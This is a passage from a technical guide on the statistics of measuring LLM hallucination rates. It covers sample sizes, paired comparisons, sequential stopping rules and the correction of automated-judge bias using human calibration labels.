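V_prompts is the variance between the prompts' own hallucination rates, and V_runs is the average variance between runs of the same prompt. Running each prompt more times reduces only V_runs's contribution to the variance of the estimate. In an example from Miller, the prompts' success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, which makes V_prompts 1/12 and V_runs 1/6. Running each prompt twice reduces the estimate's variance by a third and running it four times reduces it by half, but more runs can never reduce it by more than two thirds.

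If the hallucination rate is 8% and half of the variance is between prompts, 100 prompts give a standard error of 2.7 percentage points with one run each and 2.1 with five. Unlimited runs would reduce it only to 1.9. Running 500 different prompts once each would produce as many outputs as running 100 prompts five times, but would reduce the standard error to 1.2.

Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its outputs are, makes runs more alike but doesn't solve the problem. In Miller's example, at a temperature of zero, the model either always succeeds or always fails on a given prompt. V_runs disappears, but V_prompts triples to 1/4, so the total variance is unchanged and extra runs can no longer reduce it. The evaluator may also measure a different rate from the one users experience at the normal temperature.

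A single run can misrepresent how a model usually responds to a prompt. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four small models, 20 times each at various temperatures, and had other models label the responses as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label from a single run differed from the majority label on about 7.5% of prompts. When all runs used the same temperature, the figure was 1.3% at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1.

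These labels concern refusals, but the same thing can happen with hallucinations. This doesn't mean a rate based on single runs is off by 7.5 points. Suppose a model hallucinates in 40% of runs on every prompt. A single run contradicts the majority label 40% of the time, yet the average of single runs over many prompts is close to 40%, the correct rate. Majority labels would give 0%. One run per prompt is therefore enough to estimate an overall rate, while repeated runs help identify which prompts are risky.

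In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) ran about 90 safety prompts three times each and then 100 times each. For all four models, fewer prompts passed all 100 runs than passed all three. We should expect this even if the models behaved identically in both tests, because a prompt with a 2% chance of failing any given run has a 94% chance of passing three runs but only a 13% chance of passing 100. Anyone who reports the share of prompts with at least one failure should therefore also report the number of runs.

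Broadwater found that estimated failure rates on 90 prompts stabilized after roughly 20 to 50 runs per prompt. Even a stable estimate can be far from the failure rate on other prompts.

### Prompts that differ from real use

An evaluator can widen an interval to allow for related items, but widening it can't correct for prompts from the wrong population. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats a large enough sample and a representative one as separate requirements.

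Allaf and Ozcan put a false premise, such as an invented treatment protocol, into 45 of their 100 questions. Serious errors occurred in 26.7% of responses to those questions and in 1.8% of responses to the others. The overall rate of 13% therefore depends on the share of questions with a false premise. If that share were 2% in real use and the two error rates stayed the same, the overall rate would be about 2.3%, far below the published interval of 10% to 16%. Allaf and Ozcan say their rates don't describe ordinary use.

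A test can be unrepresentative even when participants write their own prompts. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), participants did this under instructions meant to provoke hallucinations. According to the paper, the results are less informative about how models behave when people pursue their own goals.

Convenience samples, such as questions contributed by colleagues, have a less obvious bias. Colleagues may remember strange failures but forget routine requests, or send in easy questions because they already know the answers. Random selection can also bias the results if it gives items the wrong chances of being chosen. When Qiu chose SWE-bench repositories with equal probability, small ones counted as much as large ones, and the average score was three to four points too low. In the tests that took all 40 tasks from one repository, nine of the 12 repositories had too few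 tasks to be chosen, so reweighting the results could not have represented them.

Logs record what users asked in the past. People may stop asking questions that a model handles badly, then try harder ones after an upgrade. In a long conversation, the user's later messages also respond to the old model's answers, so replaying them to a new model can produce exchanges that would never have happened.

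Confidence intervals do not account for differences between the test prompts and real use, because their formulas use only the hallucination count, the sample size and sometimes a correlation between items.

The same applies to anything else the evaluator holds fixed, including the judge. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) generated questions from simulated mental health patients, collected about 29,000 answers from three models, and had several other models judge them. Under one judge, questions with little detail led to more advice to see a doctor than detailed ones did. Under another, the same answers showed the opposite effect, and both differences were statistically significant. The size of the differences in hallucinations between patient groups also depended on which model answered and which one judged.

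Agreement between the judges on the advice labels was very low, with an average kappa of 0.118. The judges were all small models, so better ones might agree more often. Liu and colleagues' findings show that a significant result with one judge may not hold with another, however many answers the test includes. They didn't test whether results from simulated patients carry over to real ones.

### Drawing a sample from real use

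A law firm that wants to test a model on its associates' requests can't sample future requests, so the closest available list might be last month's log. The firm should check what the log leaves out, such as requests from people who opted out of data collection.

The evaluator should then pick the requests with a random number generator. Taking the first 100 would overrepresent whatever people were working on that morning, and taking those that users flagged would overrepresent failures. If a few associates send most of the requests, their questions may be related. Drawing one request per person can avoid this, but the evaluator then needs to weight each result by the number of requests that person sent. Otherwise, someone who uses the model once a month would count as much as someone who uses it all day.

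A stratified sample fixes the mix in advance. Suppose 60% of the firm's requests are for summaries, 30% are questions about statutes and 10% are for case citations, with true hallucination rates of 3%, 10% and 25%. The evaluator draws requests at random within each type and combines the results using the types' shares of real use, W:

rate = Σ W_h p_h

SE = √( Σ W_h² p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h )

The overall rate is 7.3%. With 60, 30 and 10 requests of the three types, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a simple random sample of 100. The gain in precision is small here, but the sample is guaranteed to include ten citation requests.

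Stratification helps more when the mix of items would otherwise vary a lot. On MATH-500, another mathematics test, Qiu drew whole categories of problems at random, so the mix of subjects and difficulty levels changed between samples. Ordinary intervals then had 58% coverage, compared with 99% when the mix was fixed.

The weights are needed when the sample sizes don't match the shares. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a check in which people reviewed seven responses from a group of 78 and seven from a group almost four times as large. The results were weighted to correct for the difference in group size. If the law firm's evaluator drew equal numbers of each type of request and averaged the outcomes without weights, the expected rate would be 12.7% instead of 7.3%.

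Weighting can't correct for requests that had no chance of being selected. If a tenth of the firm's requests are confidential and the evaluator estimates a hallucination rate of 8% for the rest, the overall rate could be anywhere from 7.2%, if the model never hallucinates on confidential requests, to 17.2%, if it always does. Sampling error would widen this range. To narrow it, the evaluator would need either access to some of the confidential requests or an explicit assumption about how similar they are to the others.

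## How many outputs to test

The number of outputs to test depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. About 100 outputs are enough to estimate a typical hallucination rate to within five percentage points. Showing that a model hallucinates in fewer than one output in a thousand takes about 3,000 outputs, even if none of them contains a hallucination.

The sample sizes in this section are for independent items. If the items come in groups, the evaluator should multiply the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With five questions per document and a correlation of 0.3, for example, 707 independent questions become about 1,560. The evaluator then has to read 312 documents instead of 707, but label more than twice as many answers.

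### Estimating a rate to a given margin

The margin of error is the distance from the estimate to either end of its interval, or about 1.96 standard errors. Solving for the number of outputs gives

n = 1.96² p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the rate the evaluator expects and d is the margin. For an expected rate of 8% and a margin of 5 points, n is 3.84 × 0.0736 / 0.0025, or 114 after rounding up.

| Expected rate | ±5 points | ±2 points | ±1 point | ± a quarter of the rate |
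|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 31 | 189 | 753 | 3,012 |
| 8% | 114 | 707 | 2,828 | 707 |
| 20% | 246 | 1,537 | 6,147 | 246 |
| 50% | 385 | 2,401 | 9,604 | 62 |

The first three margins are absolute, and the last is relative to the rate. An absolute margin requires fewer outputs when the rate is low, but the result may be of little use. At a true rate of 2%, a test of 31 outputs has a 53% chance of finding no hallucinations. Even a margin of one percentage point is wide at rates around 2%, since it covers 1% to 3%, or 100,000 to 300,000 false answers in ten million.

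A relative margin requires more outputs when the rate is low, because the margin depends on how many hallucinations the test finds. A margin of a quarter of the rate requires about 60 hallucinations, which takes about 700 outputs at a rate of 8% and 3,000 at 2%. A margin of half the rate requires only about 15 hallucinations, and a margin of a tenth requires almost 400.

The formula comes from the Wald interval, so for small tests it gets the width about right but not the position. If 9 of 114 outputs (7.9%) are hallucinations, the Wilson interval runs from 4.2% to 14.3%. That is about ten points wide, as planned, but it extends further above the estimate than below it.

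### Showing that a rate is below a limit

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know whether the rate is below a limit, such as 1%. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, treat this as a hypothesis test. The evaluator assumes that the failure rate is at or above the limit, and certifies the model only if the results would be unlikely in that case. The test can still lead the evaluator to certify a bad model or reject a good one, but its design caps the chance of the first error, usually at 5%.

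The simplest plan is to certify the model only if none of the outputs is a hallucination. By the same reasoning as the zero-count bound, the number of outputs for a limit L is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − L)

rounded up. This gives 59 outputs for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

This plan rejects many good models. If a model's true rate is 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% limit, there is a 45% chance that at least one of 299 outputs is a hallucination. The evaluator can reduce this risk by permitting one or two hallucinations, but the test then has to be longer. For c permitted hallucinations, n is the smallest number that satisfies

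Σ (from i = 0 to c) C(n, i) Lⁱ (1 − L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05

The left side is the chance that a model exactly at the limit passes. The last three columns of the table give the chance that a model fails the test for the 1% limit, although its true rate is lower:

| Permitted | Outputs for 5% limit | For 1% limit | For 0.1% limit | Fails at true 0.1% | Fails at true 0.2% | Fails at true 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
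| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 | 26% | 45% | 78% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 | 8% | 24% | 68% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 | 3% | 13% | 61% |

A model whose hallucination rate is half the limit will usually fail each of the three tests. To have about an 80% chance of passing, it would need a test of roughly 2,000 outputs that permits up to 12 hallucinations. A developer should therefore estimate how far below the limit the model's rate is likely to be before choosing a test. If the rate is only slightly below, improving the model may take less work than showing that it meets the limit.

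*An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025) tested models on questions about life-cycle assessment, the study of products' environmental impact. Reviewers found no hallucinated citations from some models, but because the study had few data points, it concludes only that their rates are below about 10%. It gives the number of outputs needed as at least one divided by the hallucination rate, which is ten for a rate of 10%. That minimum is far too low for a test, because a model with a 10% rate has a 35% chance of producing ten outputs without a hallucination. Supporting "below 10%" with 95% confidence takes 29 outputs, all free of hallucinations.

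### Comparing two systems

A comparison needs more outputs because both rates are uncertain. By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens in about 5% of tests of two equally good systems. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size if it exists, and evaluators often aim for 80%. To exceed 1.96 standard errors in 80% of tests, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. If each system answers its own set of prompts, the number of prompts per system is

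n = 2.80² [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a difference between hallucination rates of 8% and 4% takes about 550 prompts per system. With only 100 each, the power is about 22%, and the observed difference must be at least 6.6 points to be significant. A test of this size that detects the true four-point difference will therefore exaggerate it.

Comparing a system's measured rate with a known rate takes a smaller sample than comparing two measured rates, because only one of the rates is uncertain. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives a formula for this and calculates that it takes 185 items to detect a rise from 5% to 10% and 477 to detect a rise from 5% to 8%. Comparing 5% with 10% using two separate samples would take 432 items in each. The one-sample test is valid only if the baseline is known, and a rate of 5% measured on 100 outputs is too uncertain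 to count as known.

A better way to save labels is to give both systems the same prompts. Some prompts are hard for any model, and a test with separate prompts may happen to give one system more of them. With shared prompts, both systems face the same hard ones. McNemar's test, the standard method for such pairs, ignores prompts on which both systems hallucinated or neither did. If b prompts failed only the first system and c failed only the second, the test statistic is

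(b − c)² / (b + c)

If the systems are equally good, either one is equally likely to be the one that failed on each of these b + c prompts. A statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. When b + c is small, the evaluator should instead calculate the exact probability from the binomial distribution.

The required number of shared prompts depends on how often the systems disagree. If B and C are the expected shares of prompts that fail only the first and only the second system, the formula given by Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, becomes

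n = 2.80² [ B + C − (B − C)² ] / (B − C)²

Suppose 6% of prompts fail only the first system, 2% fail only the second and 2% fail both. The rates are again 8% and 4%, but the formula gives 385 shared prompts. Slightly different approximations give up to 393, so 390 is a reasonable number to plan for. With 390 prompts, the evaluator would expect about 23 to fail only the first system and 8 to fail only the second, which gives a statistic of 7.3.

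The last column of the next table assumes, as in this example, that half of the better system's hallucinations occur on prompts that also fail the other system:

| Rates to tell apart | Different prompts, per system | Shared prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 197 | 150 |
| 8% and 4% | 550 | 385 |
| 4% and 2% | 1,139 | 778 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,316 | 1,562 |
| 8% and 6% | 2,551 | 1,562 |

The saving can be larger. Kotawala compared the accuracy of five small models on four tests and found that, across 40 comparisons, the formula for separate prompts typically required 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. Pairing would not reduce the number of prompts needed if the systems' hallucinations were unrelated.

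Planners who adjust for pairing can easily halve the required number of questions by mistake. In Kotawala's example, comparing two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3 between their answers takes 1,028 shared questions. A planner who includes only one model's variance in the formula, then multiplies the result by 1 − 0.3, gets 515. To catch this mistake, planners can check that the formula gives about 1,470 questions per model before the adjustment for correlation.

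When questions are grouped, the sample size needed to compare systems depends on the design effect for the difference between them, which can be much larger than expected. One comparison on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, would have needed 432 questions if they were independent, but needed 13,621 once Kotawala accounted for the grouping by subject. The increase was so large because the gap between the models was concentrated in a few subjects.

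In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) had a model review 213 prescriptions twice, once from memory and once with text from the drugs' package inserts in its prompt. It hallucinated on 42 prescriptions without the text and 10 with it. It hallucinated only without the text on 33 prescriptions, only with it on one, and both times on nine. The difference was clear, with a continuity-corrected McNemar statistic of 28.3. A hospital sampling rule had fixed the number of prescriptions, and Liu and colleagues made no power calculation beforehand. About 50 prescriptions would have been enough to detect an effect this large.

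A result that isn't statistically significant may not rule out a large difference. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares two ways of choosing video frames for a model. The model answered 18 of the 200 questions correctly only with one method and 17 only with the other. By the paper's calculation, the test had 80% power only for differences of at least 8.3 points. The observed difference is half a point, with a 95% interval of nearly six points either way, so either method could still be several points better.

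### A 50-item comparison

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested two ways to make a model abstain when it lacks evidence. One is an instruction in the prompt, and the other is a separate program, called a gate, that blocks an answer if the model's repeated answers disagree, change when the question is rephrased, or contain little of the supplied text. Each of three models answered 50 items with neither method, with each method alone, and with both.

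For GPT-3.5-turbo, the hallucination rate was 50% with neither the instruction nor the gate, 6% with the instruction alone and 4% with both. On 50 items, those rates are 25, 3 and 2 hallucinations, so adding the gate to the instruction lowered the count by one. The 95% Wilson interval is 2% to 16% for 3 in 50 and 1% to 13% for 2 in 50.

The published totals don't show whether the two remaining hallucinations were among the original three, but McNemar's test gives the same result regardless. It counts only the prompts on which one setup hallucinated and the other didn't, and these could split one to none, two to one, or three to two. In each case the exact p-value, the chance of a split at least this uneven if the setups are equally good, is 1. Even if all such prompts favor the same setup, there must be at least six of them for the result to be significant.

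If both setups are run on the same prompts, detecting a drop in the hallucination rate from 6% to 4% with 80% probability would take about 400 prompts, assuming that adding the gate never causes a new hallucination. With 50 prompts, the chance of detecting it is about one in 2,000. If each setup were run on different prompts, each would need about 1,860 for the same 80% chance.

Another result suggests that chance alone can change the count by this much. The combined setup blocks an answer if either method would, so it should never hallucinate more than the instruction alone on the same answers. But in a separate test of 100 questions, GPT-4o-mini hallucinated twice with the combined setup and never with the instruction alone, probably because the model ran with some randomness and answered differently the second time.

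Hintsanen defines a hallucination as answering when the model should have abstained. One of the last two cases was a wrong answer to an answerable question, so only one hallucination remained by that definition.

The study does support a larger claim, because the drop from 25 hallucinations to 2 is significant regardless of how the two sets of failures overlap (p < 0.00001). The gate also made a clear difference for GPT-3.5-turbo in the 100-question test, where the model hallucinated 38 times with the instruction alone and never with the instruction and gate combined. But the correct response to every question in that test was to abstain, so a gate that blocked everything would have scored perfectly. Hintsanen ran no significance tests, describes the work as a demonstration of a mechanism, and calls for larger samples. Those would be useful before anyone adopts the combined setup, which needs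 about 22 model calls per question.

### Stopping early

All of these plans fix the number of outputs in advance. An evaluator who checks the results along the way and stops when they look good gets more false positives, because each check is another chance to get a significant result by luck. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* calculates this effect for two equally good treatments. With a 5% threshold at each check, the chance of at least one significant difference is 8% with two checks, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 37% with 100.

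Adding outputs after seeing the results also makes tests against a limit less reliable. Suppose an evaluator plans 299 outputs for a 1% limit and finds one hallucination. The table allows one hallucination in 473 outputs, so the evaluator tests another 174 and, if a second hallucination turns up, continues to 628. Each plan on its own has at most a 5% chance of certifying a model whose true rate is 1%. Moving to the next plan whenever one fails raises that chance to 9.3%.

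If a few checks are enough, the evaluator can schedule them in advance and use a stricter significance threshold at each one. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* describes two common rules for five equally spaced checks. The Pocock rule requires a p-value below about 0.016 at every check. The O'Brien-Fleming rule starts very strict and loosens to about 0.04 at the last check. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* finds that O'Brien-Fleming thresholds keep false positives near 5% for yes-or-no outcomes. With one early check, they raised the maximum sample size from 500 to between 502 and 519, depending on which reasons for stopping were allowed.

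Other methods allow a check after every output. For a limit of 1%, the evaluator picks a lower rate that the model might plausibly have, such as 0.2%, and keeps a running score:

1. Start the score at 1.
2. For each sound output, multiply it by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008.
3. For each hallucination, multiply it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2.
4. Certify the model if the score reaches 20.

Each factor is how many times more likely that output would be at a rate of 0.2% than at 1%. If the true rate is 1%, the factors average exactly 1 (0.99 × 0.998/0.99 + 0.01 × 0.2), so the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the true rate is above 1%, the average factor is below 1 and the chance is even smaller.

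The score reaches 20 after 373 outputs if there are no hallucinations, 574 if there is one and 775 if there are two. These numbers are 21 to 25% higher than in the fixed plans, but the evaluator can stop or continue at any point. A model with a true rate of 0.2% would pass after about 620 outputs on average. The evaluator has to choose the lower rate before testing. With a lower rate of 0%, a test with no hallucinations would need only 299 outputs, as in the fixed plan, but a single hallucination would permanently reduce the score to zero.

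Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use the same idea to estimate a model's accuracy. They keep a score against every possible accuracy and discard a value once its score reaches 20. The values remaining at each step form a confidence sequence, a series of ranges with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true accuracy. An ordinary confidence interval has no such guarantee if the data determine when to stop. *CELEUS* (2026) notes that methods for choosing the most informative test questions often have the same weakness. In Hsu and Shekhar's experiments, choosing questions at random sometimes worked better than more elaborate rules.

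Being free to check results constantly can increase the number of questions a comparison needs, by a factor of 2.15 in Kotawala's analysis of MMLU-Pro. Two or three scheduled checks are usually a better trade-off.

An evaluator can also stop when the estimate is precise enough, whether the rate looks good or bad. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested software from the UK AI Security Institute that ends an evaluation when a Bayesian interval is narrow enough or has almost stopped shrinking. In nine evaluations of about 2,000 planned trials each, it would have skipped 57 to 97% of the trials and changed the score by an average of 0.6 points. The items have to be in random order, because a run of easy ones at the start could end the test too soon.

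When the measured rate is below 1%, the software treats the interval as five times as wide. Pilditch designed this adjustment for rare successes, such as a model occasionally managing a dangerous task. Someone measuring hallucinations should therefore score a hallucination as 1 and a sound output as 0. With the opposite scoring, a model that rarely hallucinates would have a rate near 100%, and the adjustment would never apply.

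### Many models or subgroups

Testing many differences at once also makes false positives more likely. If an evaluator makes ten independent comparisons between equally good systems, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% threshold is 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides that threshold by the number of comparisons. To keep 80% power for each comparison, the evaluator then needs about 1.5 times as many prompts for five comparisons, 1.7 times as many for ten and, as Kotawala calculates, 2.1 times as many for 40. When several systems answer the same prompts, the evaluator can first use Cochran's Q test to check whether they differ at all. This test is an extension of McNemar's test, and Allaf and Ozcan applied it to their five models.

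Small subgroups give imprecise rates, which is a problem even without a significance test. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* checked 300 references from three models and found errors in 55%. It also reports 30 separate rates, one for each model on each topic, each based on only ten references. If five of the ten are wrong, the Wilson interval runs from 24% to 76%. Even if every true rate were 55%, chance alone would almost always produce at least one rate of 30% or lower and at least one of 80% or higher, so a chart of the 30 rates would seem to show good and bad topics.

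An evaluator who needs a rate for each subgroup should choose a sample size for each one. At an expected rate of 8%, a margin of error of five percentage points takes 114 outputs per subgroup, or 684 for six subgroups. If that is too many, *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) recommends an empirical Bayes estimate, which combines a subgroup's own rate with a prediction from the other subgroups. The more items a subgroup has, the more weight its own rate gets.

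In a simple version of this method, the weight on the subgroup's own rate is τ² / (τ² + σ²/n), where τ is how much true rates typically vary around the prediction and σ²/n is the sampling variance. Suppose none of ten outputs on a topic is a hallucination, the other topics predict 8%, and τ is five percentage points. The weight is about 0.25, so the estimate is 6% instead of 0%. Fogliato and colleagues found that such estimates were more accurate than the subgroups' own rates and had narrower intervals, which contained the true rate about as often as they should. The estimate can still hide an unusual subgroup, so an evaluator who suspects one should collect more items from it.

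### Guessing the expected rate

Every formula for a margin or a comparison requires a guess at the rates. If an evaluator plans 707 outputs for an expected rate of 8% and the true rate is 20%, the margin will be about three points instead of two. Assuming a rate of 50% is always safe, but a two-point margin would then take 2,401 outputs. A better choice is the highest rate that seems plausible.

A wrong guess about the hallucination rates matters more when comparing two systems. Suppose the evaluator plans 550 prompts per system to tell 8% from 4%, but the true rates are 4% and 2%. The second system's rate is still half the first's, but the power is only about 50%. If the true rates are 16% and 12%, the difference is still four points, but 80% power would require about 1,180 prompts per system.

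A pilot test can replace the guess, as long as it isn't too small. With 4 hallucinations in 50 outputs, the Wilson interval runs from about 3% to 19%, so a margin of two points could require anywhere from about 290 to 1,470 outputs. *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, a study of chatbots for cancer information, used 240 samples in its pilot and calculated that it needed 372. The odds of a hallucination were 9.5 times higher in one group than in another in the pilot, and the final figure was 9.4. Smaller pilots can be much further off, and planners who go ahead only after an encouraging pilot will tend to overestimate the difference. Planning for the smallest difference that would change a decision is safer.

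### Starting from a fixed budget

If money or time has already fixed the number of outputs, the evaluator can use the same formulas to see what the test can support:

| Outputs | If none is a hallucination, the rate is below | If 8% are, the interval is | From 8%, the other system's rate must be at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 2% to 23% | not possible |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4% to 15% | almost 0% |
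| 300 | 1.0% | 5% to 12% | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6% to 10% | 4.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 7% to 9% | 6.1% |

The last column assumes 80% power and a separate set of that many prompts for each system. Testing both systems on the same prompts would usually make it possible to detect somewhat smaller differences.

Thirty outputs are enough to reject a bad model, since 10 hallucinations in 30 give an estimated range of 19% to 51%. They are also useful for an early check, because they have a 95% chance of revealing any given kind of failure that occurs in at least 9.5% of outputs. With 100 outputs, an evaluator can roughly estimate one system's hallucination rate, but can't reliably detect that another system's rate is half as high. A test of 300 that finds no hallucinations supports an upper limit of 1% on the rate, and 1,000 outputs are enough to distinguish a rate of 8% from one a little under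 5%.

With a budget for 3,000 labels, it may be better to test 1,500 outputs and have two people label each one. At a hallucination rate of 8%, the margin of error would grow only from about 1.0 to 1.4 points, and the evaluator would learn how often the labelers disagree.

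## Using an automated judge to extend a small set of human labels

An LLM judge can label 10,000 outputs for much less than people would charge to label a few hundred. With that many labels, sampling error almost disappears, but the judge's mistakes can make the share of outputs it flags differ from the true hallucination rate. Evaluators can correct for those mistakes with a calibration set, a smaller set of outputs that both people and the judge have labeled. The corrected rate still has an error range, which can be wider than the range from the human labels alone.

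### Why the raw rate is biased

A judge's sensitivity (Se) is the share of hallucinations it flags, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of sound outputs it passes. If the true hallucination rate is p, the judge flags p × Se of all outputs correctly and (1 − p)(1 − Sp) of them by mistake, so the expected share of flagged outputs is

f = p × Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% checks 10,000 outputs, of which 375 (3.75%) are hallucinations. It flags about 319 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,625 sound outputs, or about 481. That makes 800 flagged outputs, so the raw rate is 8%, more than twice the true rate. The usual 95% interval around the raw rate, from 7.5% to 8.5%, excludes the true rate.

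The bias can also go the other way. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that there is one true rate at which false alarms and misses cancel. For hallucinations, it is

(1 − Sp) / ( (1 − Sp) + (1 − Se) )

which is 25% for this judge. The raw rate is too high when fewer than 25% of outputs are hallucinations and too low when more are. For GPT-5-mini in Valjakka and colleagues' study, the errors would cancel at about 41%, close to the human rate of 44.6%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, GPT-5-mini would report about 15% for a model that hallucinates 5% of the time.

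### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the equation for p gives the true rate:

p = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.80, or 3.75%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. The formula requires a judge that does better than chance, so that the denominator, called Youden's J, is above zero.

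In practice, the evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity. Suppose people label 200 more outputs, drawn at random from the same source as the 10,000. About 7.5 of them will be hallucinations and 192.5 will be sound. With n judged outputs, m₁ hallucinations and m₀ sound outputs in the calibration set, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

SE = (1/J) √( f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² Se(1 − Se)/m₁ )

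This comes to 2.0 percentage points, for a margin of about 4 points. The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of 2.6 points, so using them only to correct the judge would give a less precise estimate.

Almost 90% of the variance comes from the specificity term. A one-point error in the estimated specificity moves the corrected rate by 1.2 points, because it changes the presumed number of false alarms among all the sound outputs. A one-point error in sensitivity moves it by only 0.05 points, so sensitivity adds far less to the final error even though its standard error is 13 points, compared with 1.6 points for specificity.

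The correction can produce a negative rate. If the judge wrongly flags 16 of 192 sound outputs in the calibration set, its estimated false alarm rate is 8.3%, which is more than the 8% of outputs it flagged overall. With a true specificity of 95%, about 3% of calibration sets would have 16 or more false alarms.

This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026), which counted recommended titles that don't exist in a catalog and checked an LLM judge against 201 human labels. On a film catalog, three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. Ravikumar attributes this to having only three confirmed hallucinations among the film labels, but the judge's false alarms are a better explanation. The published error rates imply that the judge wrongly flagged one of 40 genuine films (2.5%), and three of the four models had raw hallucination rates below that.

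### The interval and the allocation of labels

Lee and colleagues recommend an interval based on the standard error above, with small adjustments to the counts, much like those in the Wilson interval. The evaluator adds about two flagged and two passed outputs to the judged set, and one right and one wrong verdict to each of the two calibration groups. After recalculating every quantity from these counts, the evaluator shifts the estimate by

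d = 2 × 1.96² × ( p × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ − (1 − p) × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ )

and goes 1.96 standard errors either way, cutting off anything below 0% or above 100%. For the example, the interval runs from 0% to about 8.4%, so it still includes the uncorrected rate. In simulations with 1,000 judged outputs and 200 calibration labels, these intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw rate almost never did, except near the point where the judge's errors cancel.

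An evaluator may be able to choose how many hallucinations and how many sound outputs go into the calibration set. For a fairly accurate judge, Lee and colleagues find that the interval is shortest when

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/f − 1) √( (1 − Sp) / (1 − Se) )

The rule gives 174 sound outputs and 26 hallucinations here, for a margin of 4.0 points, compared with 5.2 for an equal split. But a random sample, with about 192 sound outputs and 8 hallucinations, does just as well. The rule also assumes the evaluator can find enough hallucinations. The suggested pilot has ten of each kind, and at a hallucination rate of 3.75%, finding ten at random would take about 267 labels, more than the whole budget.

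### When the corrected judge beats human labels alone

Lee and colleagues also work out when this correction gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and it can label unlimited outputs, the true rate has to lie within

½ ± √( ½ − 1/(4J²) )

A judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity helps when the hallucination rate is between about 17% and 83%, and one with 95% for both helps between 6% and 94%. If both are below about 85%, the judge doesn't help at any hallucination rate. At a hallucination rate of 3.75%, both would have to be about 97% for the judge to help.

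On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, none of the seven judges tested was accurate enough for the correction to beat the votes alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. On AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

These results show a limit of the Rogan-Gladen correction rather than of judges in general. The correction uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors. If people found 8 hallucinations in 200 random outputs, for example, it does not use that count as direct evidence about the rate.

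### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the human labels differently. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for any study with a few trusted measurements and many machine predictions. For an average such as a hallucination rate, it is close to a method that survey statisticians already used. Suppose people find 8 hallucinations in the 200 calibration outputs, and the judge flags 7 of those and 10 sound outputs:

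1. Take the judge's raw rate on the 10,000 outputs, 8%.
2. Find how far the judge's rate exceeds the human rate on the calibration set. Here it is 17/200 − 8/200, or 4.5 points. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this measure of error the rectifier.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first, which gives 3.5%.
4. Calculate the margin as 1.96 √( s²_judge/n + s²_diff/m ), where s²_judge is the variance of the judge's labels, s²_diff is the variance of the judge's label minus the human label, and m is the number of calibration outputs.

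The method does not estimate the judge's sensitivity or specificity, and its estimate of the hallucination rate is unbiased however bad the judge is. With the error rates in the example, the margin of error is about 3.2 points, which is narrower than with the Rogan-Gladen correction but wider than the 2.6 points from the human labels alone. It is wider than with human labels alone because the judge's false alarms make the differences between judge and human labels vary more than the human labels themselves.

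*PPI++* (2023) fixes this problem with a tuning parameter, λ, that sets how much weight the judge gets:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the calibration set)

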